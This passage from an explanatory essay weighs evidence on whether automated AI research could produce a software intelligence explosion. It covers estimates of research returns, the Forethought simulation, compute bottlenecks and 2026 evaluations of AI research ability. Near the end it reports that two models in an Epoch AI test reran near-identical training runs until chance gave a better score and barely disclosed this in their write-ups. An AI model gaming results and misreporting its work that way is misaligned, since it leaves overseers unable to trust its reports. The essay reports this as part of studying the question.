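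Their more damaging objection concerns computing power and rests on a calculation from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's staff grew by about 85% a year and its spending on computing power by about 130%, both continuously compounded. Over the same period, the training efficiency of language models grew by about 110% a year, so it roughly tripled annually. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, close to the figure for computer vision, but this attributes all the progress to the growth in staff.

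To share the credit, the critics looked at what OpenAI paid for. In 2024 it spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which puts the share of computing power at 59%. Including only research staff and adding their shares in the company, among other corrections, raises it to about 75%. In a competitive market, each input's share of spending should match its contribution to output. With a weight of about two-thirds on computing power,

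growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

λ/β = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

With computing power fixed, labour's weight of one-third reduces this estimate to an r_cog of about 0.3. If author counts are a proxy for total research input, the same correction reduces the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning to about 0.5.

Davidson and Houlden's model supports the same conclusion. It gives labour a weight of one half, yet their adjustment for experiments lowers r by only a quarter. If computing power for experiments had grown as fast as labour, that weight would cut r from 4 to 2, and the chain of adjustments would end at 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the number of really useful experiments has hardly grown. If so, computing power contributed less to past progress than OpenAI's budget suggests.

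The critics also doubt that the law of motion applies to an intelligence explosion. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, not by orders of magnitude in a few years. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

They propose experiments to replace some of this guesswork. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They could also vary data and algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as the largest AI models, which few organisations can afford. Even with good data, the estimates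 might be wrong because the model used to calculate returns is flawed.

### Newer measurements of software progress

According to Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Eth and Davidson have pointed out that a threefold gain each year is too low. The essay lists central estimates from 2024 and 2025 that range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, mostly for the main training run. Its own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers often keep their use of computing power secret and because models can score well on a benchmark without being equally good at real work.

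In the calculation above, raising the yearly gain from 3-fold to 10-fold only doubles r, though Epoch AI writes that it should raise r several times over. The increase is smaller because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. This change raises r_cog from about 0.3 to 0.7, and even a 50-fold yearly gain would give only 1.1.

These figures are in units of training efficiency. If each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, 0.7 becomes about 1.3. Their adjustments for fixed hardware scale and worsening returns would then lower that estimate to about 0.5. The newer measurements therefore strengthen the case for acceleration but do not settle it.

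### Did past gains depend on growing scale?

Fast progress would also be misleading if much of it came from using old ideas on bigger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) try to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most removals changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that scale.

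In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

Epoch AI concludes that existing estimates overstate r because they count gains that came from larger training runs as results of research. The estimates already partly allow for this, since Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for fixed hardware scale cuts r by 44%. Software could also still improve on fixed hardware. With computing power held at the 2023 level throughout, the 2023 methods would be 3,360 times as efficient as the 2012 ones. But the Transformer alone would account for a 352-fold gain, and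 all other changes together for less than a tenfold gain. Progress on fixed hardware might therefore come in rare jumps. Researchers might also miss the next such idea if its advantage appears only at a scale too large for them to test.

Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to the 2023 scale means going about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest LSTM runs. They acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs might shrink the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the recent progress, partly because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in the size of training runs. If AI researchers could keep making better data on the same hardware, growing scale would matter less than the LSTM comparison suggests.

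## The 2025 Forethought simulation and the limits set by computing power

The value of r_cog determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down once AI does all the research. It leaves open how fast progress would be at the start and how far it could go. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought therefore has four inputs, and they ran it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

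| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r_cog at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, the exponent on labour in the law of motion, affects how sharply progress accelerates or slows. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress about 23% faster.

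The simulation starts when an AI company deploys ASARA. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, and that it accounted for half of all AI progress and growth in computing power for the other half. A year of AI progress is therefore equivalent to two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

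### Guessing the speed-up and the limits

ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden drew on several guesses about how much faster software would then improve. Five AI researchers in a survey thought on average that overall progress would be 5 times as fast, which converts to about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the figure for software was 28 times. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast of rapid AI progress, led to an estimate of 21 times.

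The law of motion gives a speed-up of about 15 times. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second exponent is larger because faster thinking causes no crowding. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than most of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

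Forethought estimated the effective limits in two stages. The human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assumed that training ASARA would take 10^28. ASARA would therefore learn four orders of magnitude less efficiently than people do. They widened this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

The second stage covers how much better than a human a machine could learn. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, which is very little for its size compared with language models. Correcting that might save 1 to 5 orders of magnitude. Better teaching material might bring a gain of 3 to 300 times, and escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, 3 to 100 times. Multiplying all the gains on the full list gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the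 upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some items might overlap.

The two stages add up to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

### The median run

With every input at its median, the initial speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. Under the law of motion, the next doubling takes about 97% as long. The value of r_cog falls in equal steps from 1.2 to zero at the effective limits. The acceleration ends when r_cog drops below 1, about a sixth of the way to those limits.

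The limits are 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, so progress accelerates for only about 15 doublings. By then a doubling takes between eight and nine days, and the pace is about a third faster than at the start. After about 28 doublings the pace is back to its starting level, and it keeps slowing. The first three years' worth of progress takes a little over seven months, and the first full year brings about 4.4 years' worth. The initial jump in speed accounts for most of this, and later acceleration adds little.

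Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption that returns fall in equal steps could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply while software is still far from its limits, if many of the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of those limits.

### Results and variants

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. The same amounts of progress happened within four months in 41% and 12% of the runs. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after the language model GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came another three years after ChatGPT.

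The one-year results depend little on r_cog. Achieving three years of overall progress in one year from software alone requires six years of software progress, or an average of six times the recent pace. Ten years of overall progress would require 20 times the recent pace. Under the range used for the initial speed-up, there is a 60% chance that it exceeds 6 and a 17% chance that it exceeds 20. A constant pace after the initial jump would therefore give almost the same results as the simulation. Acceleration matters much more over four months, when a constant pace would give a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten, compared with 41% and 12% in the simulation.

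A large initial speed-up can therefore bring fast progress even when r_cog is below 1. With a speed-up of 32, an initial r_cog of 0.8 and the other inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes less than three days and the second about 5% longer. Progress keeps slowing, but the first year still brings about three and a half years' worth.

One variant of the simulation allows for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. For progress to double in speed, training runs must take half as long, and developers use up one doubling of software to shorten them. A pace that previously doubled after five doublings of software now doubles after six. This hardly changes the results. But the variant assumes that developers can always trade efficiency for shorter training, so it doesn't address Ord's concern that there may be a minimum time between generations.

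In another variant, AI's contribution to research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once. Its median r_cog is 1.7 and its limits are 9 to 19 years away, because it starts earlier, when less of the possible improvement has happened. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles, to 32%. Davidson attributes the increase to the more favourable inputs. With the original inputs, gradual automation would make the takeoff slower, because earlier systems would use up some of the easy gains.

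In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the calculations looked far more rigorous than the evidence justified. The paper allows a gain of 3 to 30 times for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, and the critic asked why the gain could not be 300 times, or three million. Davidson conceded that this estimate was especially ungrounded. It came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he accepted that a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic outcomes, would be fair. He still thought the guesses carried some information, and that a precise model let others see what their own assumptions implied.

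He also tested a wider range, raising the upper bound on gains beyond the human brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years in one by about ten percentage points. The original range strongly affects the ten-year figure because, in 40% of the runs, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, which makes that outcome impossible.

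### When labour cannot replace experiments

The assumption that matters most is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power for experiments is exactly 1. At that value, more labour always helps, however little computing power each researcher has. Below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on what any amount of labour can achieve. The general formula is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

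where σ is the elasticity and the two inputs start with equal weight. Setting labour and computing power to 1 at the start and holding computing power there gives the following increases in research input:

| Elasticity (σ) | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 30 times | no ceiling |
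| 2 | 240 times | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.67, the value Davidson used in 2023 for substitution between tasks, ASARA could not speed up research eightfold. An elasticity of 0.9 also implies a ceiling, but progress could become very fast before reaching it. A low elasticity would also reduce r_cog. As labour outgrows computing power, additional labour contributes less, so r_cog falls towards zero even if software is far from its effective limits.

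Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the threshold depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, software progress becomes explosive when λα exceeds β, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If it is above 1, labour can eventually replace computing power, so α no longer matters and λ only has to exceed β. If it is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

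To estimate the elasticity, σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the ratio of computing power to staff should rise by σ%.

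This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But larger models need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also ran a version that used as its input the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its biggest models. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because each calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while each experiment near the scale of the biggest models became more expensive.

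Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

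An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with how AI companies behave. If the number of frontier experiments never grew and extra labour were useless without them, companies would have gained nothing from hiring thousands of researchers. A value between zero and 1 fits better, and the table shows how much the results vary within that range.

Eth and Davidson mention methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts, and supporters of a software intelligence explosion propose several other ways around the bottleneck. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect abundant AI labour to run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and waste less computing power. The researchers they interviewed guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%, slightly less than the 50% that Davidson and Houlden's median inputs imply. This gives the model some support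 over a tenfold change, but with ASARA, computing power per unit of labour would fall 900-fold.

Small experiments help most if their results carry over to large models. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that such a one-off gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It could make the initial speed-up larger, but progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

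Some algorithms show their advantage only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion. He guesses that the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data. His argument is weaker for the computer vision estimate of 1.4, because that estimate covers a decade of growth in computing power.

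### Tests of AI researchers in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were good enough at research for people to test some of these workarounds directly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI uses computing power for experiments in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed its experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single graphics processor. They compared the results with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions.

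The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts in less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, multiplying experimental computing power by 2.3 makes progress about 28% faster. The effect would be much larger if the multiplier kept rising along with software. If it rose as fast as labour, useful experiments would no longer lag behind labour, and r_cog would double from 1.2 to 2.4. The model may already include part of this gain, though, because it counts better research ability as extra labour.

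The trend also may not carry over to real AI development, because companies run many experiments at once on far more hardware and seldom have a quick, reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

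Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the problems and the small budget than to a weakness of AI.

They also added their trend to a 2026 economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that better AI was not yet raising research effort fast enough for progress to sustain itself. Including the gains in experimental efficiency makes progress self-sustaining for most plausible values, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the case for self-sustaining progress becomes much weaker, and it fails entirely once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

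*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required a new idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for the models.

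The test covers only one invention, and matching a published success is harder than completing a typical research project. The test gives no estimate of r_cog or the elasticity, but it shows that these models fell well short of ASARA, the system whose arrival starts the simulation. It also shows that people would have to check the work of AI systems that exaggerate their research results, and the simulation leaves out this checking.

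Choosing what to work on is another part of research that Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but did much worse on specific approaches. However, this comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

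These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.
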